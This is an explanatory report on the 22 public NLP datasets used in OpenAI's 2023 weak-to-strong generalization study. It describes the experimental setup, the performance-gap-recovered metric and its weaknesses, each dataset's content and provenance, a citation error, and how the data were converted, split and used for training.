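# The 22 NLP classification datasets of OpenAI's 2023 weak-to-strong generalization study

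## What is the suite, and what experiment was it made for?

In December 2023, researchers at OpenAI published a study of whether a weak language model can usefully train a stronger one. Their largest test bed was a set of 22 public datasets from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The datasets cover ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and several other domains. The researchers turned each one into a yes-or-no task, in which a model reads a text and chooses between two answers. This report calls the set "the suite", after the researchers' phrase "full suite of standard NLP tasks".

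Burns, Izmailov and colleagues wrote *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) while working on OpenAI's Superalignment team, formed earlier that year to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. The main method for steering models at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good behavior from bad. Burns and colleagues ask what happens when they can't, for instance when a model writes a million lines of complicated code and someone must judge whether the code is safe to run. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the post that announced the paper, calls people in that position "weak supervisors".

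Nobody could study that situation directly in 2023, since it requires a model more capable than its human supervisors. Earlier research had mostly been limited to theory and toy problems, or had studied people supervising the models of the day. The OpenAI team used an analogous setup in which a small model takes the place of the human and a large model takes the place of the superhuman system. The large model gets all its training labels from the small one, and the experimenter measures how much of the large model's ability this training brings out. The setup works with any pair of models and any task that has known answers, and experiments run quickly because they need no human raters.

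### The three models

Each experiment starts from base models. A base model has gone through pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection, and has had no further training to make it follow instructions or behave like an assistant. Finetuning means training such a model a little more, on a much smaller set of examples, so that it performs one particular task. For each dataset Burns and colleagues finetune three models:

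1. **The weak supervisor.** They finetune a small base model on the dataset's true labels. They then run it on examples that it did not train on and keep its predictions, which become the weak labels.
2. **The strong student.** They finetune a large base model on the weak labels. The true labels play no part in its training.
3. **The strong ceiling.** They finetune the same large base model on true labels. Its accuracy serves as an estimate of what the large model can do on the task when the supervision is good.

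All three models then answer the same test questions, and the researchers score them against the true answers.

The weak supervisor is trained on true labels so that its mistakes come from its limited ability. Such mistakes tend to cluster on particular kinds of examples, which makes them harder to correct than labels flipped at random. The third step and the scoring also use true labels, which nobody would have in the situation the experiment imitates. Burns and colleagues use them there for measurement, and they acknowledge that they checked results against the true labels many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they kept GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the NLP tasks out of that development work.

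The suite's weak labels are soft labels, meaning that each is a probability rather than a yes or no. If the supervisor gives a proposed answer a 0.7 probability of being correct, the soft label is 0.7. A hard label would round this to 1, discarding the supervisor's uncertainty.

In the simplest version of the experiment, which the paper calls naive finetuning, the student trains on these labels with ordinary cross-entropy loss. Write q for the soft label and p for the student's own probability of "yes". The loss on one example is

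−[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

and it is smallest when p equals q. With a soft label of 0.7, a student that also outputs 0.7 incurs a loss of about 0.61 (using natural logarithms). A student that outputs 0.99 incurs a loss of about 1.39, even if "yes" is the right answer. So the training signal pulls the student toward a copy of its supervisor, doubts and errors included.

Burns and colleagues accept that with unlimited training data, naive finetuning would lead the student to imitate its supervisor perfectly. They hope the student can do better because of what it learned in pretraining. If it can already represent the difference between a correct and an incorrect answer, the weak labels only have to indicate which task is wanted, and a short round of finetuning on limited data may do that before the student has picked up all of the supervisor's mistakes. The paper describes this as eliciting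 an ability rather than teaching one, and uses "weak-to-strong generalization" to mean that a student ends up more accurate than the labels it trained on.

### Performance gap recovered

Raw accuracy is awkward for comparing students across 22 datasets of different difficulty. A student at 75% might have gained a great deal over its supervisor or nothing at all. Burns and colleagues therefore report a ratio, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

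PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the accuracy of the weak supervisor, and the other two terms are the accuracies of the strong student and the strong ceiling. For example, if the supervisor reaches 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, the student has gained 15 of a possible 20 points, so PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no more accurate than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it has reached the ceiling. Papers often give PGR as a percentage.

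PGR can fall below 0 or rise above 1. It is negative when the student performs worse than its supervisor. It exceeds 1 when the student outperforms the ceiling, which is possible because the ceiling is only another finetuned model and not a true upper limit. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of models that predict human preferences, students trained with the best method scored on average 0.11 points higher than models trained on true labels, when tested on the same kind of data they were trained on.

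The more serious weakness is that PGR divides by the gap between supervisor and ceiling accuracy. When that gap is very small, trivial differences in accuracy become large differences in PGR. If the supervisor reaches 89% and the ceiling 90%, a student at 89.5% has a PGR of 0.5. Half a point more accuracy would raise its PGR to 1, and half a point less would lower it to 0. In the earlier case, with its 20-point gap, the same half point changes PGR by only 0.025.

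Half a point is well within measurement error. On a test set of 1,000 questions, an accuracy of around 90% has a standard error of just under one point, about as large as the whole gap in this example. Some but not all of that error cancels because all three models answer the same questions.

Even a wide gap magnifies noise in the PGR somewhat. In one text-classification experiment in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), the gap was about 21 points. The student's accuracy was 0.775 with an error bar of 0.009, and the corresponding PGR was 0.421 with an error bar of 0.042, nearly five times as large.

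In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, Guo and Yang (2024) ran the experiment on openly available models, including a pairing in which Mistral-7B supervised Llama3-8B. These two are similar in size, so the gaps were small. On HellaSwag, a commonsense dataset in the suite, there was no gap to recover, because the supervisor scored 0.894 and the supposed ceiling 0.891. The naively finetuned student scored lower than both, at 0.866. The numerator and denominator of the PGR formula are then both negative, so a student almost three points below its supervisor would get a PGR of about +9. Guo and Yang treat PGR as invalid in such cases and leave the entry blank.

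Two more of their results make a useful comparison, although neither dataset is in the suite.

| Dataset and model pair | Weak | Student | Ceiling | Student minus weak | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), Mistral-7B to Llama3-8B | 0.116 | 0.092 | 0.126 | −2.4 points | −2.43 |
| ETHICS commonsense, Llama2-7B to Llama3-8B | 0.790 | 0.605 | 0.865 | −18.5 points | −2.44 |

The PGRs in the last column are practically identical, so they don't distinguish two very different results. In the first row, the student lost a couple of points on a task that none of the three models could do. In the second, weak supervision badly hurt the performance of a student that could have been good at the task.

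This matters most when someone averages PGR across the suite. If 21 datasets had a PGR of 0.5 and one had a PGR of −2.4, the mean would be 0.37, but the median would still be 0.5. Burns and colleagues use the median across tasks for their headline NLP figures, so a few extreme ratios have little effect on them. To interpret the PGR of an individual dataset, the reader still needs the underlying accuracies.

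Later researchers have dealt with the problem in different ways. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports plain test accuracy instead of PGR, on the ground that accuracy gives a more detailed picture. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* reports the distance to the ceiling in percentage points, which involves no division. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, keeps the ratio but uses two models chosen partly for the substantial performance gap between them and partly because the small one did better than chance. Anthropic's summary of that work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), still explains the measure in the same terms, from 0 for a student no better than its teacher to 1 for the best that the strong model could do.

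### The models and the three settings

OpenAI ran its experiments on base models from what the paper calls the GPT-4 family. They share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, and the largest took roughly ten million times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest. In the conference version of the paper, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) plot each model's size as a fraction of GPT-4's compute. A supervisor and a student from this family therefore differ mainly in scale, which makes comparing them cleaner than comparing models from different companies, such as Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, which differ in more than size.

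In the paper, "GPT-2-level" refers to a model size within the GPT-4 family, not to GPT-2 itself. OpenAI's earlier models GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 do not belong to this family, according to a footnote. The paper's best-known result is that GPT-4, finetuned on a GPT-2-level model's labels, typically recovered about half of the gap on NLP tasks. A researcher who uses the public GPT-2 as the supervisor is running a somewhat different experiment.

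The suite was one of three settings in the paper. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model has to produce the best first move. The weak label there is the single move the weak model rates most likely, not a probability. The third was reward modeling for ChatGPT, in which the model predicts which of two responses a human labeler preferred. OpenAI used proprietary data for this setting. Anthropic's HH dataset, a public collection of human preferences that came with OpenAI's released code, is not among the 22 datasets in the suite.

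## Which 22 datasets are in it, and why these?

Burns and colleagues list the 22 datasets in an appendix, with a citation for each. They say little about what the datasets contain and nothing about how large they are, so the descriptions and sizes in the table below come from the datasets' creators. The sizes are only roughly comparable because some rows count questions and others count sentences or pairs of texts. For datasets that were originally multiple-choice, the table shows the version used in the study, in which the model reads one proposed answer at a time.

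| Dataset | Original source | What the model reads | What it must judge | Original size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Clark and colleagues, 2019 | A Wikipedia passage and a yes-or-no question | Whether the answer is yes | 15,942 questions |
| CosmosQA | Huang and colleagues, 2019 | A passage from a personal blog, a question and an answer | Whether the answer is correct | About 35,600 questions |
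| DREAM | Sun and colleagues, 2019 | A conversation, a question and an answer | Whether the answer is correct | 10,197 questions |
| QuAIL | Rogers and colleagues, 2020 | A passage of fiction, news, blog or personal story, a question and an answer | Whether the answer is correct | About 15,000 questions |
| MultiRC | Khashabi and colleagues, 2018 | A paragraph, a question and an answer | Whether the answer is correct | About 6,000 questions |
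| HellaSwag | Zellers and colleagues, 2019 | The start of a description and a possible continuation | Whether the continuation is the real one | About 70,000 questions |
| PIQA | Bisk and colleagues, 2020 | A practical goal and a way of reaching it | Whether the method is the right one | About 21,000 questions |
| Social IQa | Sap and colleagues, 2019 | A social situation, a question and an answer | Whether the answer is correct | About 38,000 questions |
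| MCTACO | Zhou and colleagues, 2019 | A sentence, a question about time and an answer | Whether the answer is plausible | 13,225 question-answer pairs |
| SciQ | Welbl, Liu and Gardner, 2017 | A science question and an answer | Whether the answer is correct | 13,679 questions |
| OpenBookQA | Mihaylov and colleagues, 2018 | An elementary science question and an answer | Whether the answer is correct | 5,957 questions |
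| QuaRTz | Tafjord and colleagues, 2019 | A question about how one quantity affects another, and an answer | Whether the answer is correct | 3,864 questions |
| ETHICS, Justice | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2020 | A statement about how someone treats, or ought to treat, another person | Whether the statement is reasonable | About 26,500 statements |
| ETHICS, Deontology | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2020 | A request and an excuse, or a role and a supposed duty | Whether the excuse or duty is reasonable | About 25,300 examples |
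| ETHICS, Virtue | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2020 | A short scenario and a character trait | Whether the person shows the trait | About 38,000 examples |
| ETHICS, Utilitarianism | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2020 | Two short scenarios | Which is more pleasant for the person in it | About 22,800 pairs |
| ANLI, round 2 | Nie and colleagues, 2019 | A passage and a claim | Whether the passage establishes the claim | 47,460 examples |
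| CoLA | Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2019 | One sentence | Whether it is grammatical | 10,657 sentences |
| WiC | Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2018 | Two sentences that share a word | Whether the word has the same meaning in both | 7,466 pairs |
| PAWS | Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019 | Two sentences made of nearly the same words | Whether they mean the same | 108,463 pairs |
| SST-2 | Socher and colleagues, 2013 | A sentence or phrase from a film review | Whether it is positive | About 70,000 sentences and phrases |
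| Twitter Sentiment | Naji, 2012 (the OpenAI paper cites a different work; see below) | A tweet | Whether it is positive | 1,578,627 tweets |

### Reading comprehension

In five of the datasets, the model reads a passage and then judges an answer to a question about it. BoolQ has the simplest format, because its questions already have yes-or-no answers. People typed these questions into Google's search engine, and BoolQ pairs each one with a paragraph from Wikipedia. The people asking had not seen the paragraph, so it often answers them only indirectly. In an invented example, the question is "can you drive through the channel tunnel", and the passage explains that motorists get through the tunnel by loading their cars onto a shuttle train. The reader has to infer that the answer is no.

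CosmosQA requires more inference beyond the text. Its passages come from personal blogs, and its questions are about the likely causes and effects of what the blogger describes. For example, if a blogger writes that she got home drenched and put her shoes by the radiator, a question might be why she put them there. "She wanted them to dry" would be correct, even though this isn't stated in the passage. Each question originally had four possible answers, and sometimes the right one was "none of the above".

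The conversations in DREAM come from exams for Chinese learners of English. Its creators found that about 85% of the questions need information from more than one sentence, and about a third also need commonsense knowledge. In a typical case, one speaker mentions a ticket's price, the other replies that students pay half, and the question is how much a student will pay.

MultiRC requires this kind of combination. Crowd workers, people paid to do small online tasks, wrote questions that a reader can answer only by putting several sentences together. The number of correct answers varies from question to question, so someone taking the original test can't find the right answer by ruling out the others and has to judge each one separately.

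QuAIL mixes four kinds of text and nine types of question. Some questions can be answered from the passage alone, and some require outside knowledge, such as how long an event usually lasts. For others, the correct choice is that there is not enough information to answer. Burns and colleagues wrote short instructions for QuAIL and six other tasks for a side experiment in which models answered without finetuning. Their QuAIL instruction describes the passage as news, although news is only one of the four kinds of text.

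### Everyday and temporal commonsense

The next four datasets have much shorter texts, often only a sentence or two, and the model has to rely on everyday knowledge to classify them.

HellaSwag items begin with a few lines from a video caption or a how-to article on WikiHow. The model judges whether a proposed continuation is the real one. In an invented example, a man props a ladder against a house and carries a bucket up to the gutter. In the real continuation he scoops out wet leaves, while in a false one he might pour the bucket over the ladder and wave at the roof.

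The false continuations are the reason for HellaSwag's difficulty. A language model wrote a large number of them, and Zellers and colleagues then filtered them against a second model, in a procedure called adversarial filtering:

1. They trained a classifier, based on Google's BERT language model, to tell real continuations from machine-written ones.
2. They threw out the machine-written continuations that the classifier recognized easily and put others in their place.
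3. They trained a new classifier on the revised set, and repeated the process until the classifiers had little success.
4. They had people check the results, to make sure that a human reader could still pick out the real continuation.

People scored over 95% on the finished four-way questions, while the best models in 2019 scored below 48% and guessing would give 25%. Later models can do much better. Mistral-7B reached 0.894 on HellaSwag in Guo and Yang's 2024 experiment.

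PIQA, short for Physical Interaction Question Answering, covers practical knowledge of objects. If the goal is to remove a screw with a worn head, for example, the sensible method might be to press a rubber band between the screwdriver and the screw, and the wrong one to press it between the screw and the wall. The two methods in a pair often differ by only a few words. PIQA's creators also used a milder kind of filtering, removing items that simple classifiers could get right from patterns in the wording alone.

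The questions in Social IQa are about people's motives, feelings and likely next steps. For example, Robin lends a neighbor a drill, the neighbor returns it broken, and the question is how Robin will feel. The correct answer is "annoyed." Some of the wrong answers come from other questions about the same situation so that they sound natural. "Sorry" would be a good answer if the question were about the neighbor, so a model can't rule it out as unrelated to the situation.

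MCTACO's questions cover five aspects of time: how long events last, how often they happen, when they typically happen, what order they come in, and whether a state of affairs is likely to continue. If Lena brushes her teeth before bed, two minutes and three minutes are both plausible durations, but two hours is not. A question can therefore have several right answers, as in MultiRC. MCTACO came with a development set and a test set but no training set, so anyone who finetunes a model on it, as the OpenAI team did, has to split the data themselves.

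### Science and qualitative reasoning

Most of the questions in SciQ are like those in a school science exam. Crowd workers wrote the questions from passages in science textbooks, with the help of a model that generated possible wrong answers. An item might pair the question "Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?" with the proposed answer "carbon dioxide".

OpenBookQA is named after exams in which students may consult a book. The "book" is a collection of 1,326 elementary science facts, and answering each question requires one of these facts plus some outside knowledge. The paper's title, *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, is an example. The book includes the fact that metals conduct electricity, but the reader has to know that armor is made of metal.

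QuaRTz contains questions about how a change in one quantity affects another. Each question applies one of 405 general sentences to a particular case. For example, the sentence might be that heavier objects need more force to move, and the question might be whether Ana's full cart or Ben's empty one is harder to push. QuaRTz is the smallest dataset in the suite, and each of its questions originally had two possible answers.

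All three datasets include background text that researchers can show the model or leave out: a supporting passage in SciQ, a fact in OpenBookQA, and a general sentence in QuaRTz. This choice can change the task considerably. A SciQ item is close to reading comprehension with the passage, but tests recall of the science without it. The OpenAI paper doesn't state which version its finetuning experiments used. In the side experiment with written instructions, Burns and colleagues describe a SciQ item as a question followed by an answer and don't mention a passage. EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab that later repeated the experiment on openly available models, trained on SciQ both with and without the supporting text.

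### Ethics

ETHICS is a collection of moral judgments about everyday situations, divided into five parts that cover different ideas in moral philosophy. The suite includes four of these parts, each as a separate dataset.

The Justice part contains statements about treating people fairly and about what they deserve. A made-up example is, "I usually water my neighbor's plants when she travels, but I didn't this week because her brother was staying there." This explanation is reasonable, but "because she likes jazz" would not be.

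Deontology is the branch of ethics concerned with duties. Some items in this part are about whether an excuse releases a person from a request. For someone who has agreed to collect a parcel, it is a good excuse that the post office is closed today and a bad one that stamps are ugly. Other items name a role, such as teacher or landlord, and propose a duty that may or may not belong to it.

In the Virtue part, the model reads about a person's behavior and a character trait, and judges whether the behavior shows the trait. If Tom walks two miles to return a lost wallet, "honest" fits and "greedy" doesn't. The Utilitarianism part uses pairs of scenarios that people ranked by how pleasant each would be for the person in it. Eating soup in the garden would rank above eating the same soup and finding a hair in it.

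ETHICS deliberately avoids real dilemmas and keeps examples on which the people labeling them agreed. A high score therefore means that a model can predict widely shared moral judgments, but gives little information about how it would handle a contested question. The benchmark also has two test sets, an ordinary one and a harder one filtered against models. The OpenAI paper doesn't state which one the study used.

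The suite omits the fifth part, on commonsense morality, where Guo and Yang's student model scored far below its supervisor.

### Inference

In natural language inference, a model reads a passage and a claim and decides whether the claim follows from the passage. In the original three-way format, the passage either establishes the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. The suite has one dataset of this kind, the second round of Adversarial NLI (ANLI).

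ANLI is difficult because people wrote its claims to try to fool a model. A crowd worker received a passage, usually from Wikipedia, and a target answer, such as "contradicts". The worker then wrote a claim that fitted the target and tried to make the model choose a different answer. When the model got it wrong, other people checked that the target answer was correct. The test set contains only claims that passed this check, while the training set also includes claims that the model got right.

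A successful claim might require a small calculation. Suppose the passage reports that a festival began in 1974 and took place every summer until 1985, except in 1981, and the claim is that it took place fewer than eight times in the 1970s. This follows from the passage because there were six festivals from 1974 to 1979, but the words of the claim appear nowhere in it.

Nie and colleagues collected the data in three rounds and trained stronger opponent models between rounds. In the second round, the workers faced RoBERTa models (Facebook's improvement on BERT) already trained on the first round's data. The OpenAI paper lists this round as "FLAN ANLI R2", after FLAN, a collection of existing datasets that Google researchers had put into a common instruction format. The paper doesn't explain why it uses only the second round.

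### Grammar, word sense and paraphrase

CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, consists of example sentences from linguistics books and articles. Linguists often illustrate a rule with a sentence that breaks it, so their publications are a good source of subtly wrong sentences. "The child slept the blanket" would be an example, because "sleep" does not take an object of that kind. CoLA has the shortest inputs in the suite apart from the sentiment datasets, and it requires no knowledge beyond the language itself.

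In WiC (Word-in-Context), the model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, the "bank" where someone deposits a check is different from the "bank" where someone sits and fishes. The creators took the sentences from dictionaries and similar resources, which record the separate senses of a word.

PAWS stands for Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling. Its creators had noticed that models often treated two sentences as paraphrases merely because they shared most of their words, so they produced pairs with very high word overlap, only some of which mean the same thing. For example, "the bank sued the firm after the merger" and "the firm sued the bank after the merger" contain the same words but reverse who sued whom.

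They made many such pairs by swapping words, using a language model to help keep the results natural. They made others by translating a sentence into another language and back, which tends to preserve the meaning while changing the word order. People then judged the results. Models trained on an earlier paraphrase dataset scored below 40% on PAWS, worse than guessing.

PAWS is adversarial in a different way from HellaSwag and ANLI. Its creators targeted a known weakness that many models shared, but didn't test each item against a model. Models can learn to overcome this weakness, since adding PAWS examples to the training data raised accuracy to about 85%. In the suite, the weak supervisor trains on true PAWS labels before it produces labels for the strong model, so it may already have overcome the weakness by then.

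### Sentiment, and a citation that points to the wrong paper

The last two datasets concern whether a short text is positive or negative. SST-2 comes from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews that people labeled phrase by phrase. An invented positive example is "a warm and clever film that never drags". The suite uses the version in GLUE, a well-known collection of language tasks. That version leaves out neutral phrases. Most of its training examples are phrases cut from the sentences, such as "never drags", so a treebank of fewer than 12,000 sentences yields about 70,000 examples.

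Twitter Sentiment is harder to identify. The table in the OpenAI paper cites "Zhang et al. (2019)" as the dataset's source, but the only 2019 work by a Zhang in the reference list is the PAWS paper. The same table correctly cites that paper for PAWS, which contains no tweets and has nothing to do with sentiment.

The citation remains in the version of the paper that appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, but there Burns and colleagues also link to each of the 22 datasets, in the order of the table. The last link shows the dataset's source, a September 2012 page on the website Thinknook that offers Ibrahim Naji's "Twitter Sentiment Analysis Training Corpus".

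The mistake may have come from a copy of the same corpus on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and datasets. The user who posted the copy, carblacac, included a ready-made reference for use in papers. The reference lists Naji, Thinknook and 2012, but its label is "paws2019naacl", which appears to come from a reference to the PAWS paper, published at the NAACL conference in 2019. Bibliography software uses such labels to find entries, so if the OpenAI team's bibliography already had a PAWS entry under the same label, the software could have printed PAWS in both places. This would account for the error exactly, but it is a guess.

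According to its description, the copy, called *TSATC*, contains 1,578,627 tweets, each labeled 1 for positive or 0 for negative. EleutherAI reports training on all 22 of the OpenAI datasets but doesn't name its source for the tweets. Its *twitter-sentiment* dataset on Hugging Face has 1.58 million rows, including 10,000 for testing. Because the sizes match, this dataset is very likely both Naji's corpus and the one EleutherAI used in its experiments.

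The source of the tweets' labels is less certain. *Real-time event detection in social media streams through semantic analysis*, a study that used the corpus for another purpose, names two sources: a University of Michigan competition on the data-science website Kaggle, and a collection by Niek Sanders. Sanders's collection has only about 5,500 tweets and the competition's labeled data is of similar size, so together they can't account for 1.58 million. Most of the rest probably comes from Sentiment140, a set of 1.6 million tweets whose makers labeled each one automatically by whether it contained a happy or a sad emoticon. If so, many of the "true" labels in this dataset are rough guesses and some are wrong, so no model could get close to 100% accuracy, however good its supervision.

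The same study lists 1,578,627 tweets in total but only 1,048,575 after download. An Excel sheet holds exactly 1,048,575 rows below the header, so opening the file in a spreadsheet program probably cut off a third of the corpus. This is a practical reason to check which copy one has.

### How did OpenAI choose them?

Burns and colleagues give very little explanation for their choice of datasets. They describe the datasets as "popular" and say they cover ethics, commonsense reasoning, natural language inference, sentiment analysis and "other domains". They don't define popularity, state a selection rule, or mention whether they tried other datasets and dropped them.

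For the experiment to work, each dataset had to have known answers and a task that fitted a choice between two labels. Many other datasets would also have met these requirements, including MNLI (a standard inference dataset), ARC (science questions) and WinoGrande (pronoun puzzles). All three were at least as widely used as QuaRTz or MCTACO.

The OpenAI team may have chosen some datasets because they were convenient or familiar. The team used FLAN's preprocessing for some tasks, and 11 of the 22 datasets also appear in FLAN. Collin Burns, the OpenAI paper's first author, co-created ETHICS. These facts don't show how the team made its choice, but they suggest that it more likely used datasets it had at hand than sampled language tasks systematically.

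This matters for the paper's headline figures, which are medians across the 22 tasks. Readers would need some reason to think these tasks are typical before applying the medians to language tasks in general. Keeping about half of the tasks out of development doesn't provide that reason, because the held-out tasks come from the same list.

The list also leans toward ethics, which accounts for four of the 22 datasets, or 18%. The four differ in what the model has to judge, but they have the same creators and similar short, everyday scenarios. If the way people wrote and selected those scenarios makes them unusually easy or hard to learn from weak labels, it could affect all four results. Counting them as four separate pieces of evidence would then overstate the evidence. The imbalance is greater in the side experiment with written instructions, where three of the seven "representative" tasks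 come from ETHICS. Inference has only one dataset, although it is one of the four areas the paper names.

The suite also depends heavily on questions with ready-made answers, which 11 of the 22 datasets supply. Nine of these were originally multiple-choice tests with one right answer per question: CosmosQA, DREAM, QuAIL, HellaSwag, PIQA, Social IQa, SciQ, OpenBookQA and QuaRTz. The other two, MultiRC and MCTACO, list answers of which several may be right. In all 11, the model has to recognize a good answer that someone else has written. How hard that is depends partly on the quality of the wrong answers, so a dataset with carelessly written ones can be easy even when its questions are difficult.

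The datasets also vary greatly in size, with Twitter Sentiment about 400 times as large as QuaRTz. The OpenAI paper doesn't report how many examples the team used from each one, though it does say that the supervisor and the student each trained on 50,000 puzzles for the chess task. Readers therefore can't tell from the paper whether the team capped the larger datasets. This matters because a student trained on hundreds of thousands of weakly labeled tweets has far more opportunity to copy its supervisor's mistakes than one trained on a couple of thousand QuaRTz questions.

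All of the datasets are in English, apart perhaps from some stray tweets, and all predate 2021. By the dates in the table, 16 of the 22 are from 2019 or 2020, and the oldest is from 2012. FLAN came out in 2021, but it only repackaged ANLI, which was already two years old. So every dataset had been public for about three years or longer by the time of the OpenAI study, and the GPT-4 family had trained on very large amounts of text. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have "implicitly observed" many of the tasks during pretraining. They don't report checking the pretraining data for test questions.

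## How does each dataset become a yes-or-no task with weak labels?

Some of the 22 datasets, such as BoolQ and SST-2, already had two labels, but others had three labels or a list of possible answers. In an appendix to their paper, Burns and colleagues briefly describe how they put all the datasets into one format, divided each one between the supervisor and the student, and trained the models. Their description leaves some questions open. OpenAI's released code and later studies that followed the same procedure help answer a few of these, but they don't always match the paper.

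### Multiple-choice questions

A question Q with k possible answers becomes k items of the form (Q, A), one for each answer. The label is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Burns and colleagues then keep equal numbers of right and wrong answers for each question.

Here is how this works for a SciQ-style question, "Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?", with four options:

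| Answer in the item | Label | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 1 | Yes |
| Oxygen | 0 | Yes |
| Nitrogen | 0 | No |
| Helium | 0 | No |

The question has one right answer, so only one wrong answer can be kept, which reduces the four options to two items. The paper doesn't explain how the team chose the wrong answer, but the released code picks one at random.

A side experiment in the paper supports the reading that each multiple-choice question becomes two items. It used about 23,000 SciQ items, 10,000 to train the supervisors and 13,000 for the weak labels. SciQ's standard training set has 11,679 questions, which would give 23,358 items at two per question, or nearly 47,000 at four, one for each answer.

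A MultiRC or MCTACO question with two right answers and three wrong ones would contribute four items. A question whose answers were all right or all wrong would presumably contribute none.

The appendix gives no rule for turning ETHICS Utilitarianism into a yes-or-no task. Each example is a pair of scenarios, and in the original data the more pleasant one always comes first. The team must have swapped the order in some pairs, or every example would have had the same label.

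### Merging and balancing

Burns and colleagues reduce ANLI's three labels to two by grouping neutral claims with contradictions. Suppose a passage reports that Mara bought a red bicycle in May. The claim that she bought a bicycle gets a 1 because it follows from the passage. The claim that she paid in cash gets a 0 because the passage leaves it open, and the claim that she has never owned a bicycle gets a 0 because the passage contradicts it.

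Merging two labels often makes the combined class much larger than the other. Whenever one class makes up more than 55% of a dataset, the team randomly drops examples from it until the two classes are equal. For example, if ANLI had 1,000 entailments (claims that follow from the passage), 1,000 neutral claims and 1,000 contradictions, merging the last two would create a class of 2,000, or 67% of the data. The team would then drop 1,000 examples from that class, leaving 1,000 in each. A dataset with a 54–46 split would stay as it is, which may be why the paper's main text describes the classes as only "approximately" balanced.

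The paper doesn't specify which tasks used the preprocessing from FLAN, Google's collection of datasets, or whether that preprocessing included FLAN's written instructions. The exact text given to the models is therefore uncertain for the datasets in FLAN.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024), which used EleutherAI's version of the datasets, shows roughly how many examples balancing removes. BoolQ's public validation set has 3,270 questions, and 1,237 of them have the answer "no". The study's BoolQ test set has exactly twice that number, 2,474. CoLA shrinks in the same way from 1,043 sentences to 644, and ANLI from 1,000 examples to 668. OpenAI's test sets may have had different sizes.

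Balancing makes accuracy easier to interpret. About 69% of the sentences in CoLA's validation set are grammatical, so a model could score 69% by labeling every sentence grammatical. On a balanced test set, it would score 50%. But balancing also shrinks the test set, which makes the results noisier. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.2 points with all 1,043 sentences and 1.6 points with the balanced 644.

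Balanced data also suits the paper's best method for the NLP tasks, the confidence loss, which adds a term that reinforces the student's own confident predictions. To compute this term, Burns and colleagues convert the student's probabilities into yes-or-no answers, using a cutoff that makes exactly half of each batch a "yes". They acknowledge that this builds an assumption about the class proportions into training. The cutoff rule had little effect in most cases but significantly improved results in a few. The simpler losses they tried for encouraging confidence gave negative results on highly imbalanced data.

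Both kinds of balancing require true labels, since discarding surplus wrong answers requires knowing which answers are wrong. This includes the student's training data: the student never receives the true labels, but it trains on examples selected using them. People supervising a model on questions they couldn't answer couldn't prepare the data this way.

### Dividing the data

Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half. They train the weak supervisor on the true labels of one half, then train the student on the labels the supervisor predicts for the other half. If the supervisor labeled examples it had already trained on, it could repeat memorized answers, which would make its labels more accurate than they would be on new examples.

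Items that share a question or premise always go into the same half. Otherwise, the supervisor might train on the item that pairs the photosynthesis question with carbon dioxide, the right answer, and later have to label the item that pairs it with oxygen. It could mark oxygen as wrong because it had memorized the right answer, even if it had learned nothing general about plants.

The supervisor labels each item separately, so its soft labels for the same question may be inconsistent. For example, it might give carbon dioxide a probability of 0.8 and oxygen 0.6. These labels would push the student toward accepting both answers, although only one can be right.

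The experiment also needs a validation set with weak labels, for deciding when to stop training the student, and a test set with true labels, for scoring all the models. EleutherAI lists both explicitly for its own rerun. OpenAI's test sets have equal numbers of each class, so random guessing scores 50% on every dataset. OpenAI also saved the supervisor's predictions on the test questions, to measure how often the student's predictions matched them.

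The appendix doesn't specify which half the strong ceiling trains on. If it trains on the student's half, the ceiling and the student differ only in their labels. If it trains on the supervisor's half, they also learn from different questions, which adds some noise to the comparison. In OpenAI's released code, the original script trains the ceiling on the student's half. A newer script trains it on the supervisor's half, so that the same finetuned model can be the ceiling in one comparison and the supervisor in another.

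Unless the team set a limit, splitting every dataset in half also gives supervisors for large datasets much more training data than supervisors for small ones. Later studies have used fixed amounts instead. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* uses 5,000 SciQ samples to train the supervisors and another 5,000 for the weak labels. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024), which uses seven of the suite's datasets, trains the supervisor on 8,000 examples and has it label up to 50,500 new ones.

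That study also notes that test questions don't always come from exactly the same distribution as the training questions. The difference is small for these datasets, but it means that a supervisor's test accuracy, which PGR uses, isn't an exact measure of how accurate its weak labels are.

### Training the models

A language model normally ends with a layer that gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or part of a word. Burns and colleagues replace this layer with a classification head, a much smaller layer with only two outputs, one for each label. Let h be the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model, and let w₀ and w₁ be the weights of the two outputs. The probability of label 1 is then

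p = exp(w₁ · h) / [exp(w₀ · h) + exp(w₁ · h)]

The weights w₀ and w₁ start as the original layer's weights for the tokens "0" and "1". Before finetuning, p therefore depends on how probable "1" is relative to "0" as the base model's next token. Finetuning then adjusts the head along with the rest of the model.

Every model trains for up to two epochs (passes through its data) in batches of 32 examples. With about 11,700 SciQ items in each half, two epochs take roughly 730 weight updates.

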